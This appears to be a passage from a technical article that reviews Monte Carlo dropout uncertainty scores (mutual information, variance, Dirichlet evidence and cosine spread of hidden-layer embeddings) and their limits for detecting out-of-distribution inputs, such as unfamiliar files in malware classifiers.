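The argument for mutual information is that it removes the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the right weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls this "conceptually pleasing". In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue that mutual information measures conflict, while epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean ignorance.

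Their main example is a two-class model with no information about the correct class, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Its epistemic uncertainty should be as high as possible, but its mutual information is only 28% of the maximum. The maximum occurs when half the plausible models give a probability of exactly 0 and the other half exactly 1, as in the earlier case of two contradictory models. This objection matters less for detecting OOD inputs than for the theory, because both cases would still score far above a familiar file on which the passes agree.

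A more practical objection is that a lack of training data also affects the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because expected entropy averages over weight settings that the data has not yet ruled out. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of two datasets. The noise in the images stayed the same, but in three of four cases the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew. They used ensembles and a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, and did not test MC dropout.

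Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, did include it. They compared 12 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and measured the rank correlation between expected entropy and mutual information, which is 1 if both scores rank the images in the same order. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. On this evidence, the two scores mostly carry the same information.

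The correlation may depend on how the network was trained. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between estimates of the two uncertainties in a pretrained network, but 0.312 in one trained from scratch. Developers can measure the correlation in their own network by computing both scores on a validation set.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the problem comes from using a finite number of passes. When expected entropy is below $\log(2)/T$, where $T$ is the number of passes, some combinations of expected entropy and mutual information are impossible, so the two can't vary independently. This threshold is 0.069 for 10 passes and 0.022 for 32. The paper proves the exact shape of the impossible region only for two classes, the case that matters for most malware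 classifiers.

For example, suppose 31 of 32 passes give a probability of 0 for "malicious" and one gives 0.05. All the uncertainty comes from the one pass that disagrees with the others, yet mutual information is 0.0055, slightly less than the expected entropy of 0.0062. Confident classifiers produce many predictions like this, so most of their small remaining uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

The estimate of mutual information is also too low on average when the number of passes is small, and with one pass it is always zero. When the predictions differ only a little between passes, the estimate from $T$ passes is low by about $1/T$ of the true value, or 10% for 10 passes and 3% for 32. A threshold set with 10 passes may therefore be wrong for a detector that uses 100.

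For a detector, the most important question is which score finds OOD inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues used mildly corrupted photographs as OOD data and found that the best scores were often not the ones based on disagreement between predictions. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles and MC dropout networks on small images from seven of ten classes and used the other three classes as OOD data. Expected entropy often beat mutual information, although in theory it measures the wrong kind of uncertainty for this task. One possible reason is that an image from a missing class can resemble several known classes at once, so every pass gives a similarly uncertain prediction. Mutual information may still work for malware, but its theoretical meaning alone isn't enough reason to choose it.

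### Scores built from the variance

One alternative splits variance instead of entropy. For the probability of a single class,

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. For File B, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.0475 and 0.2025. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version because it avoids several of the objections to mutual information. For instance, the epistemic part doesn't change when all the passes shift by the same amount. But this version doesn't fully resolve the objection about ignorance, because the epistemic variance is 0.083 when all probabilities are equally plausible and 0.25 when half the models give 0 and half give 1.

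To detect machine faults, including types missing from the training data, *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks* (Jin, Tan et al., 2019) adds the variance over passes to the average probability of a fault. Applied to malware, this score is 0.50 for File A, 0.70 for File B and 0.99 for File C. It suits an analyst who wants to see everything that is malicious or uncertain, but it is not an OOD score, because it ranks familiar malware highest.

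Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, convert the variance into an amount of evidence. They assume that the class probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its total parameter $S$ is large when the probabilities vary little. They estimate $S$ from the average $\bar p$ and variance $s^2$ of the predicted class's probability, and define the uncertainty $u$ as

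$$S = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{s^2} - 1, \qquad u = \frac{K}{|S|}$$

For two classes and small differences among passes, $u$ is approximately four times the mutual information, so it ranks files in nearly the same order. It is also zero for File C. With few passes, the absolute value can give a lower uncertainty to predictions that disagree more. File B gets an uncertainty of 27, but four passes of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get only 8. Dividing by $T$ instead of $T-1$ when calculating the variance would prevent this.

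Hoblos and colleagues tested the Dirichlet score with 100 dropout passes. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the median uncertainty was 0.33 on test digits and 19.19 on pictures of clothing. For a classifier trained on Titanic passenger data, it was 0.026 on test passengers and 2.0 on records of forest fires. In both cases the OOD inputs were very different from the training data. On digits with heavy noise, accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, but the median uncertainty rose only to 0.53. Hoblos and colleagues compared the score with two networks that output Dirichlet parameters directly, but not with entropy or mutual information from the same dropout passes, and they gave no AUC. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the Dirichlet score detects OOD inputs better than those standard scores.

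## Measuring how far the hidden layers vary

Even when every pass gives the same probabilities, a detector can check whether the layers before the output vary between passes. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) do this with an input's embedding, the vector of activations it produces at one layer. Dropout changes the embedding on each pass, and a large variation is a further sign that the input is unfamiliar.

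The method was meant to be a low-compute improvement for systems that already use MC dropout, not a state-of-the-art detector. These systems compute the hidden layers on every pass and then discard them. The method needs no changes to the network. Unlike many other detectors, it also doesn't compare new inputs with stored training data, so it can be used where regulations or limited storage rule out keeping that data.

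All of MC dropout's samples lie around one peak of the posterior, a weakness that helps this method. Embeddings from different passes are therefore variations on the same representation, so the distance between them is meaningful. In an ensemble of separately trained networks, the same unit may respond to different features in each network, so comparing their embeddings directly would be of little use.

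### One number per layer

The method uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle $\theta$ between two vectors:

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = 1 - \cos\theta$$

Here $\|u\|$ is the length, or norm, of $u$. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. ReLU activations are never negative, so after a ReLU layer the distance can't exceed 1.

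For each input, the detector does the following:

1. Run the input through the network $T$ times with dropout on, and store the output of every layer.
2. Flatten each output into a single vector. This matters for convolutional layers, which produce grids of numbers.
3. Add 0.000001 to the embeddings, because a vector of zeros has no direction.
4. At each layer, compute the cosine distance between every pair of passes. With the 32 passes that Nguyen and colleagues use, there are 496 pairs.
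5. Keep the largest distance at each layer. This is the embedding spread.

Suppose three passes give the embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0) at some layer. The cosine distances are 0.04 for the first and second, 0.2 for the second and third, and 0.4 for the first and third, so the embedding spread is 0.4.

A network with $N$ layers gives $N$ such numbers. Nguyen and colleagues train a small second classifier on these numbers, together with predictive entropy, mutual information and maximum averaged softmax, to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

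The maximum distance tends to grow with the number of passes, since 32 passes have 496 pairs and 100 passes have 4,950. A detector tuned with 32 passes therefore needs retuning before it runs with 100. A single odd pass can also determine the score. If dropout produces an embedding of all zeros, adding the same small number to every entry makes it point equally along every axis. Its cosine distance from an embedding of (3, 0, 0, 0) is then 0.5, however similar the other 31 passes are. The average distance would be less sensitive to both problems, but it could hide a rare disagreement.

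In MalConv, the convolutional layers come before the first dropout layer, so their spread is always zero and they contribute nothing to the detector.

### Why Euclidean distance can reverse the order

Nguyen and colleagues knew of only one earlier method that used dropout embeddings in this way, and it came from face recognition. *SER-FIQ* (2020), by Terhörst and colleagues, estimates whether a photograph of a face is good enough for recognition, without training on quality labels. The network embeds the photograph many times with dropout on. The quality score falls as the average Euclidean distance between the embeddings grows.

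If that reasoning carries over to OOD detection, unfamiliar inputs should have more widely spread embeddings. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with LeNet5, a small image classifier they trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST. Their OOD inputs were images of letters from the notMNIST dataset. After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the last-layer embeddings of the letters were less spread out than those of the digits by Euclidean distance, but more spread out by cosine distance. The two groups were also easier to separate by cosine distance.

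The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors is

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

so it depends on their lengths as well as their angle. The table compares a pair of long vectors at a small angle with a pair of short vectors at a large one.

| Input | Length of both vectors | Angle between them | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 10° | 1.74 | 0.015 |
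| Unfamiliar | 2 | 40° | 1.37 | 0.234 |

The direction of the unfamiliar input's embedding varies much more between passes, but the Euclidean distance is smaller because the vectors are short. For two vectors of equal length and a fairly small angle, Euclidean distance is roughly the length times the angle in radians. Here the unfamiliar input's vectors are a fifth as long and the angle between them is four times as wide, so the product is smaller. If unfamiliar inputs have shorter embeddings and wider angles, their Euclidean spread can be larger or smaller than that of familiar inputs.

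Nguyen and colleagues also plotted the Euclidean spread of each image's embeddings against their average length. The spread grew with the length in almost the same way for digits and letters, so it added little information beyond the length, which a detector can measure with one pass instead of 32. With cosine distance, the digits and letters followed different patterns. The same thing happened in an autoencoder trained on digits without labels, although cosine distance separated the two groups less well.

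Scaling every embedding to length 1 before measuring Euclidean distance also solves the problem, because the squared distance then equals twice the cosine distance. SER-FIQ may already have done this. A copy of its code in a blog post, *SER-FIQ (Quality estimation,CVPR 2020)*, makes 100 passes and scales the embeddings this way before comparing them. If the copy is faithful, the objection applies to the distance formula that Nguyen and colleagues criticise, but not to the software.

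The blogger found that a picture wrongly detected as a face scored 0.82, against 0.88 for a clear face, and thought the gap was too small. The code converts an average distance $\bar d$ into a score of $2/(1 + e^{\bar d})$, so the average distances were about 0.36 and 0.24. The difference looks larger before the conversion, but two pictures are very little evidence either way.

### Are unfamiliar embeddings shorter?

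The argument against Euclidean distance is strongest if OOD inputs have systematically shorter embeddings. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fewer units may become active when an input lacks the features a network learned to respond to in training, which could make its embedding shorter. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives a related explanation, that the training loss pushes the network towards long feature vectors for training images. It cites several reports of shorter vectors for unknown images and uses vector length as an OOD score. It also warns that unrecognisable or adversarial images can still activate a network strongly.

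*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that OOD inputs tend to gather near a single point in a trained network's feature space. This is consistent with their small Euclidean distances, but the finding is about where different inputs lie, not how much one input's position varies between passes.

More recent work suggests that the length of the feature vector is a problem for distance-based detectors in general, but not always in the same direction. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied a detector that uses no dropout. It measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the nearest class average, after adjusting for the normal variation of the features. In many networks, the detector scored images with short feature vectors as familiar whether they were or not. These included plain black or single-colour images, which produce only small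 activations. Artificially lengthening the vectors of OOD images made the detector find more of them, and shortening the vectors made it find fewer.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 improved detection in 41 of the 44 ImageNet models tested. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the average share of OOD images also accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Two of the three exceptions were networks whose vector lengths already varied about as much as the detector assumes. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, a 2024 study of another kind of detector, found that the same scaling helped most with images very unlike the training data. In the study's example, a perfect photograph of a cat could count as OOD without scaling merely because its feature vector is unusually long.

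But Müller and Hein also found that OOD vectors are not shorter in every network, and they attribute earlier reports of shorter vectors largely to simple networks trained for a very long time. The LeNet5 result may therefore not hold for a malware classifier. Builders can check by comparing the average embedding lengths of familiar files and a few known unfamiliar ones at each layer. If the lengths differ, it makes sense to give the detector length and cosine spread as separate features, since discarding length may lose a useful signal.

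### Training time and spectral normalisation

The Euclidean result also depended on how long the network trained. After 100 epochs instead of 10, the letters were more spread out than the digits, as the SER-FIQ reasoning predicts, but the two groups still overlapped considerably. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as excessive training and probable overfitting. Test accuracy was 98.85% after 10 epochs and 98.82% after 100, a difference of three images in a test set of 10,000. Someone monitoring only accuracy could not tell when the letters had become more spread out than the digits.

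Spectral normalisation made the behaviour more stable. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, developed it for a different problem, the unstable training of image generators. It divides each weight matrix $W$ by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector:

$$\sigma(W) = \max_{h \neq 0} \frac{\|Wh\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad \bar W = \frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

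For example, a matrix that triples one coordinate and halves another has a largest singular value of 3. Once divided by 3, the matrix leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the second to a sixth of its value. Miyato and colleagues estimate the largest singular value during training by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and adds little computation.

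Functions such as ReLU don't increase distances either. So if every layer is normalised, the outputs for two inputs can be no further apart than the inputs themselves, which means the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For convolutional layers, Miyato and colleagues rearrange the filter weights into a matrix, and the bound then holds only up to a fixed factor.

With spectral normalisation, LeNet5 reached 99.27% accuracy after 100 epochs, and its Euclidean spread followed the same pattern as the ordinary network's after 10 epochs. Longer training no longer reversed the order, but the letters were still less spread out than the digits, which is the wrong order. The builder therefore still needs cosine distance to remove the effect of vector length. Spectral normalisation also improved detection in most of the image tests.

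Spectral normalisation limits how much a network can stretch distances between inputs, but not how much it can shrink them. It therefore can't by itself prevent feature collapse, in which later layers give unfamiliar inputs almost the same features as familiar ones. To limit shrinking as well, some detectors that need only one pass combine it with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Spectral normalisation also has to be applied during training, so a builder who wants to leave an existing network unchanged can't use it.

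### What the angle adds to the output scores

Cosine spread is only worth computing if it contains information that the entropy scores lack. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it does by writing the softmax function as the solution to an optimisation problem. For a vector of logits $z$ and a positive constant $\alpha$, called the temperature,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z/\alpha) = \arg\max_{y} \left( z \cdot y + \alpha H(y) \right)$$

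where $y$ ranges over all sets of class probabilities. The first term favours giving all the probability to the class with the largest logit, while the entropy term favours equal probabilities. A larger $\alpha$ shortens the vector $z/\alpha$ without changing its direction and gives entropy more weight, so the probabilities become more even. Scores based on softmax therefore depend on the length of the logit vector. The logits (1, 0) and (3, 0) point in the same direction and have a cosine distance of zero, but they give the first class probabilities of 73% and 95%.

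Adding the same constant to every logit also leaves the softmax output unchanged, but it can change the direction of the logit vector. The logits (4.6, 0) and (2.3, −2.3) both give the first class a probability of 99%, but they are 45° apart and have a cosine distance of 0.29. Cosine spread can therefore be well above zero for a file like File C in the earlier example, where every pass gives 0.99 and mutual information is zero. Hidden layers can differ in many more ways without affecting the output.

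The proof shows that angles and softmax scores measure different things, but not that the angles are wider for unfamiliar inputs. Adding a constant to both logits doesn't change the prediction, and there is no theoretical reason for such shifts to vary more between passes when a file comes from a new malware family. Nguyen and colleagues present cosine spread as a supplement to mutual information, and experiments have to show whether it helps detection.

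Nguyen and colleagues ran two simulations to support the argument, both with random matrices instead of trained networks. The first measured the lengths of embeddings in a two-layer ReLU network. With dropout only on the second layer, the lengths of the second-layer embeddings had a variance of 3124.0. With dropout on both layers, the variance rose to 4526.2, even though the average length fell from 606.1 to 501.0. The standard deviation rose from about 9% to 13% of the average length. They conclude that the random variation in length builds up from layer to layer and makes Euclidean distance less informative. This is plausible, but the angles should also get noisier when more layers have dropout, and the simulation didn't measure them. It also used no training data, so it couldn't compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

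The second simulation computed the correlations between the scores, averaged over 1,000 sets of random embeddings:

| Score | Correlation with cosine spread | Correlation with Euclidean spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Maximum averaged softmax | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Average embedding length | −0.14 | 0.32 |

In the simulation, cosine spread was almost uncorrelated with the three standard scores, as Nguyen and colleagues hoped. This only shows that it isn't redundant, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with those scores. The simulation's random embeddings also behave unlike a trained network in at least one respect. They gave a correlation of −0.31 between mutual information and predictive entropy. In the ImageNet tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, mutual information rose strongly with expected entropy, so predictive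 entropy, which is the sum of the two, should have risen as well. The correlations for cosine spread may be just as different in a real classifier.

### Comparing the two distances in a detector

Nguyen and colleagues tested more directly which kind of spread helps detection by giving each kind to the second classifier. They used LeNet5, with three image datasets as OOD data. They trained the second classifier on one OOD dataset and tested it on another, for six combinations in all. With 1,000 training examples of each class, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had an average AUC of 0.960 using the three output scores alone. Adding Euclidean spread raised this to 0.964, and adding cosine spread raised it to 0.983.

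The difference was clearer when examples were scarce. Using logistic regression (a simpler classifier that uses a weighted sum of the features) with only 10 examples of each class, adding Euclidean spread lowered the AUC in all six combinations, while adding cosine spread raised it in all six. The test used small, simple images, so it doesn't establish how much cosine spread helps with malware, but it is better evidence for choosing cosine distance than either simulation.

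The random forests also relied on some layers more than others. The spread at the third layer was about as important as predictive entropy. This is a reason to keep a separate number for each layer instead of averaging them. Another is that Postels and colleagues, in a 2020 study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, recommend using early layers to measure epistemic uncertainty because feature collapse affects later ones.

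### What cosine spread still depends on

Cosine distance removes the effect of scale. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles every embedding, which doubles the Euclidean spread and leaves the cosine spread unchanged. Cosine distance therefore avoids the problem in the earlier single-unit calculation, where larger inputs had a higher variance whether or not they were familiar. But cosine spread can't detect an input that is unusual only because its values are very large.

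The number of active inputs to a layer also affects the embedding spread. Suppose a layer has only two active inputs, equally strong and with weights that point at right angles. At a dropout rate of 0.1, there is about a 90% chance that, among 32 passes, at least one keeps only the first input and at least one keeps only the second. The embeddings from those two passes are at right angles, so the spread is 1. If the layer has 100 such inputs, any two passes have most of them in common, and the spread is usually below 0.2.

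If unfamiliar inputs activate fewer units, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, this may account for part of their greater cosine spread. That would still help a detector, but it would also raise the score of a familiar file that activates few units, such as a very small program. Checking the false alarms for such files would show whether this is a problem in practice.

Like the variance, cosine spread can miss an unfamiliar feature. It will miss the new permission in the earlier Android example because that input's weights are almost zero, so dropping it barely changes the direction of the next layer's embedding.

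## Checking whether uncertainty rises away from the training data

An MC dropout detector relies on predictions varying more between passes the further an input lies from the training data. When a network has only one or two input features, we can plot its uncertainty over the whole input space to check this. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, did so for regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. They found that the uncertainty from MC dropout was almost the same everywhere.

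### A gap in the training data

Their first task had one input, between −1.3 and 1.3, and the target was a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve. They left out all training data between −0.5 and 0.5 and gave each model 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from the rest of the range. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, a dropout rate of 0.15 on both and a weight decay of 0.0001.

For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers. They sampled the network's weights with a method that converges to the true posterior if it runs for long enough. The 95% intervals from both models widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The interval from MC dropout had nearly the same width throughout, and was sometimes narrower away from the data than near it. Noisier training data widened it, but no more in the gap than elsewhere.

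The second task had two inputs. The training points all lay outside a circle, so they did not cover the ripples in the target inside it. The Gaussian process's variance was low near the data and high inside the circle. The dropout network, now with 124 units per layer, had a constant variance even though its errors inside the circle were large. A detector based on that variance would not flag the inputs with the worst predictions.

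The predictions of networks trained from different random seeds differed most where data was missing. When Djupskås and colleagues combined the predictions of several dropout networks, the interval widened in the gap and looked more like those of the Bayesian models. It looked even more similar when they trained the networks without dropout. The widening therefore came from the different seeds, not the dropout masks, so getting it requires training several networks.

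Djupskås and colleagues write that the method needs further experiments before anyone can fully reject it. They used one set of hyperparameters throughout, so other dropout rates might have given a different result. The Gaussian process is also not a neutral standard. The covariance function they used amounts to a prior belief that uncertainty increases far from the data, as *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, points out. But the sampled Bayesian network's intervals also widened, even though it did not use that covariance function. An earlier paper, *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), also reports that dropout gave no effective uncertainty estimates on another small regression problem.

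### Why the variance cannot peak between two clusters

The variance formula for a single unit explains part of this. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout on those units only. For an input $x$, hidden unit $i$ has the same activation $h_i(x)$ on every pass, and only the masks on the way to the output change. With output weights $w_i$ and keep probability $p$, the output variance is

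$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x)) = p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2\, h_i(x)^2$$

Before the ReLU, each activation is a linear function of the input plus a constant. After the ReLU and squaring, it is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other. This function is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex, so the variance at any point between two inputs can't exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs. If the network's uncertainty is low at two clusters of training data, it must also be low everywhere on the line between them.

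Suppose the clusters are at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, and the network has two hidden units, $\max(0, x+1)$ and $\max(0, 1-x)$, with output weights of 1 and $p = 0.9$. The variance is 0.36 at each cluster but only 0.18 halfway between them, so uncertainty is lowest at the point between the clusters that is furthest from both.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove this for any fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, whatever the number of inputs. The result depends only on the form of the approximate posterior, so a better optimiser, regulariser or prior can't remove this limit. If the inputs also have dropout, they prove the weaker result that the variance at the origin can't exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surrounds it.

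Their experiments suggest that the problem comes from the approximation rather than the network. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in two dimensions. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling from the posterior, the uncertainty was much higher between the clusters than at the data. A Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide version of the network gave almost the same result. With MC dropout, the uncertainty was no higher between the clusters than at the data.

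The variance is convex because the output weights are independent. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) had already proved a similar result for networks with fixed input weights and independent random output weights. When the output weights could be correlated, uncertainty rose in the gap, even with fixed input weights. Variations in correlated weights can cancel out near the data but not in the gap. Dropout can't produce this cancellation because it draws every mask entry independently.

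The theorem puts no upper limit on the variance for a new app if an Android malware detector records each feature as 0 or 1. Every app is then a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and a corner never lies between other corners.

However, the same formula applies to a network of any depth if dropout is used only before the final layer. The variance of a logit is then a convex function of the last hidden layer's activations. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar file activations halfway between those of two familiar files, its logit variance can't exceed the larger of theirs. Restricting dropout to the end of the network saves computation but imposes this limit. The limit applies to logit variance and not to cosine spread, which none of these experiments measured.

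### What changes with more layers

A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that a dropout network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function at the same time. In their version for normally distributed weights, one unit in the second hidden layer computes the desired mean. Another computes the square root of the desired variance, and its output weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it adds the right amount of spread at each input without changing the average. The proof for dropout is more complicated because no single weight can be made almost constant, but it works for any dropout rate between 0 and 1.

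This result fails at any depth when dropout is applied to the inputs. If two inputs have very different average outputs, the variance then can't be small at both. Intuitively, a pass that drops the features distinguishing the two inputs gives both the same output.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. To check, Foong and colleagues compared the standard deviation of the infinitely wide Bayesian network with that of the approximation at 300 points along the line through both clusters. Between the clusters, MC dropout often underestimated the standard deviation by a factor of about 10, while at the clusters it somewhat overestimated it. Adding layers didn't help. They also started training from weights that already gave high uncertainty in the gap, and training removed that uncertainty. They conclude that the training objective is at least partly responsible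 for the underestimate.

One experiment used real data from a ship's propulsion system, with 14 inputs. Each model started with five labeled examples and then received 50 more labels, one at a time, each for the example with the highest variance. If the variance is informative, this should work better than picking examples at random. The table gives the test error, on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1.

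| Hidden layers | MC dropout, highest variance | MC dropout, random | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by dropout variance tripled the error compared with random choice. In deeper networks it made little difference, while the Gaussian process cut its error by about two thirds at every depth. Foong and colleagues found that MC dropout kept selecting examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty about them did not fall. They chose this dataset because they had already seen the method fail on it, so it isn't a typical case, but it shows that the problem can occur outside one- and two-dimensional examples.

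### Does uncertainty fall as data accumulates?

Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the part of a model's uncertainty that more data can reduce. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that copying the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The training loss is an average over the examples, so the copies don't change which weights minimise it, and the dropout rate is fixed in advance. They call the result "somewhat contrived", but it means that MC dropout gives the same uncertainty whether the training set contains one copy of the data or a thousand.

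Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked through an even simpler case, correcting and extending a 2016 analysis by Ian Osband. Their network adds up $K$ weights, keeps each with probability $p$, and learns to predict a set of numbers with average $\bar y$. Training by squared error makes all the weights equal, and the variance of the output becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \frac{K p (1-p)\, \bar y^2}{(Kp - p + 1)^2}$$

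The formula does not include the number of examples or their spread. To test it, Verdoja and Kyrki trained networks with 500 weights on 3,200 numbers with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of either 1 or 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula predicts a variance of 0.050, and they measured 0.058 when the standard deviation was 1 and 0.076 when it was 10. At a rate of 0.5, the prediction was 0.199 and the measurements were 0.214 and 0.249.

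The variance of a mean estimated from 3,200 independent numbers is their variance divided by 3,200, which gives 0.0003 for the less noisy data and 0.031 for the noisier data. The correct value is 100 times larger for the noisier data, but the dropout variance was only 31% larger at one dropout rate and 16% larger at the other. Changing the dropout rate affected the dropout variance much more than changing the data did.

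Foong and colleagues point out that such results assume a fixed weight decay, whereas the derivation with a fixed prior requires the decay to shrink as the dataset grows. In Verdoja and Kyrki's network, shrinking the decay would make the problem slightly worse, because the weights would grow towards the values they would have without decay and the variance would rise with more data.

The formula also makes the variance proportional to the square of the predicted value. Verdoja and Kyrki saw a similar effect in small ReLU networks without a bias on the output layer. When they added a bias and trained on a constant target with noise, training moved the constant into the bias and reduced the weights to zero, so every pass gave the same output at every input.

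Defenders of the method reply that the dropout rate should not stay fixed. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall learn the rate during training. They accept that a fixed rate is a weakness, because the network can then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which worsens the fit. One term in the KL divergence from the prior pushes the rate towards 0.5, but its influence fades as the dataset grows, and fitting the data pushes the rate down. An on-or-off mask has no useful gradient, so during training they replace it with a number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0 or 1.

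On synthetic data, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty also fell. For linear regression, *Deep Insights* proves that the best dropout rate goes to zero with unlimited data, so the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point. But the same chapter found that the objective could be a poor way to choose the rate. In one setting, the objective was better with a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, although the network without dropout had the better test log-likelihood. Osband and colleagues add that learning the rate doesn't guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how close it gets to exact inference.

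Learning the dropout rate mostly resolves the objection about the amount of data, but a detector also needs uncertainty to rise away from the training data. Each layer uses the same rate for all inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, the variance is a convex function of the input at every dropout rate, so learning the rate can't create a peak in the gap in the training data.

### Whether MC dropout is Bayesian

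Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object to the approximate posterior itself. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, they fitted a curve with 10 weights to noisy data from a known function. Dropout can produce only $2^{10} = 1024$ versions of the fitted curve, and none of them was the true function, so the dropout distribution gave it zero probability. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for several normal distributions.

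This is less serious for a detector than it sounds. Any finite collection of networks, including an ensemble, gives the exact true weights a probability of zero, but it can still make good predictions.

Their objection to the shape of the distribution matters more. Dropout always gives a posterior with many separate peaks, even when the true posterior has only one. The peaks are at the learned weights and at the points reached by setting some of those weights to zero. Dropout determines their positions, which don't show which other weight settings would fit the data. This is compatible with the earlier point that MC dropout samples around only one peak of the true posterior, because the extra peaks are artefacts around a single set of learned weights.

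Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which dropout changes the Bayesian model by adding a prior that favours weights of exactly zero. *Deep Insights*, which defends the method, reaches a similar conclusion. It starts from a "spike and slab" prior, under which each row of weights is either all zeros or a draw from a normal distribution. The approximate posterior then looks much like dropout, except that the data helps determine how likely each row is to be zero. With ordinary dropout, the builder sets that probability. Le Folgoc and colleagues object to this because the masks come from the prior and are never fitted to the data.

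The two sides therefore agree on much of the mathematics but disagree about whether the result should be called Bayesian. The passes measure how much a prediction changes when the network loses some of its units, and this matters more for OOD detection than the name. The change may be larger for unfamiliar files, but the Bayesian derivation doesn't guarantee it.

### Far from the data but also far from the boundary

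A classifier adds another complication, because the softmax function comes between the logits and the uncertainty score. Alarab, Prakoonwit and Nacer (2021), in *Illustrative Discussion of MC-Dropout in General Dataset*, trained a classifier on 1,000 points from two classes in two dimensions. It had two hidden layers and a dropout rate of 0.4, and they used 100 passes to calculate the mutual information for three new points:

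- A point far from all the training data, and also far from the boundary between the classes, had a mutual information of 0.
- A point near the boundary, in an area where the boundary moved a lot between passes, had a mutual information of 1, the maximum for two classes if the logarithms are to base 2.
- A point where the two classes overlapped had a mutual information of 0.229, because the boundary there hardly moved.

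The low score in the overlap is desirable, since the uncertainty there is mostly aleatoric. But the score of zero means that MC dropout completely failed to detect an OOD input. The same thing happened when one class formed a ring around the other, and points beyond the outer ring got a confident label however far away they were. Alarab and colleagues conclude that MC dropout responds to the variability of the decision boundary and can't handle OOD data. Three points and two artificial datasets are too little evidence for such a general claim, but there is a simple reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

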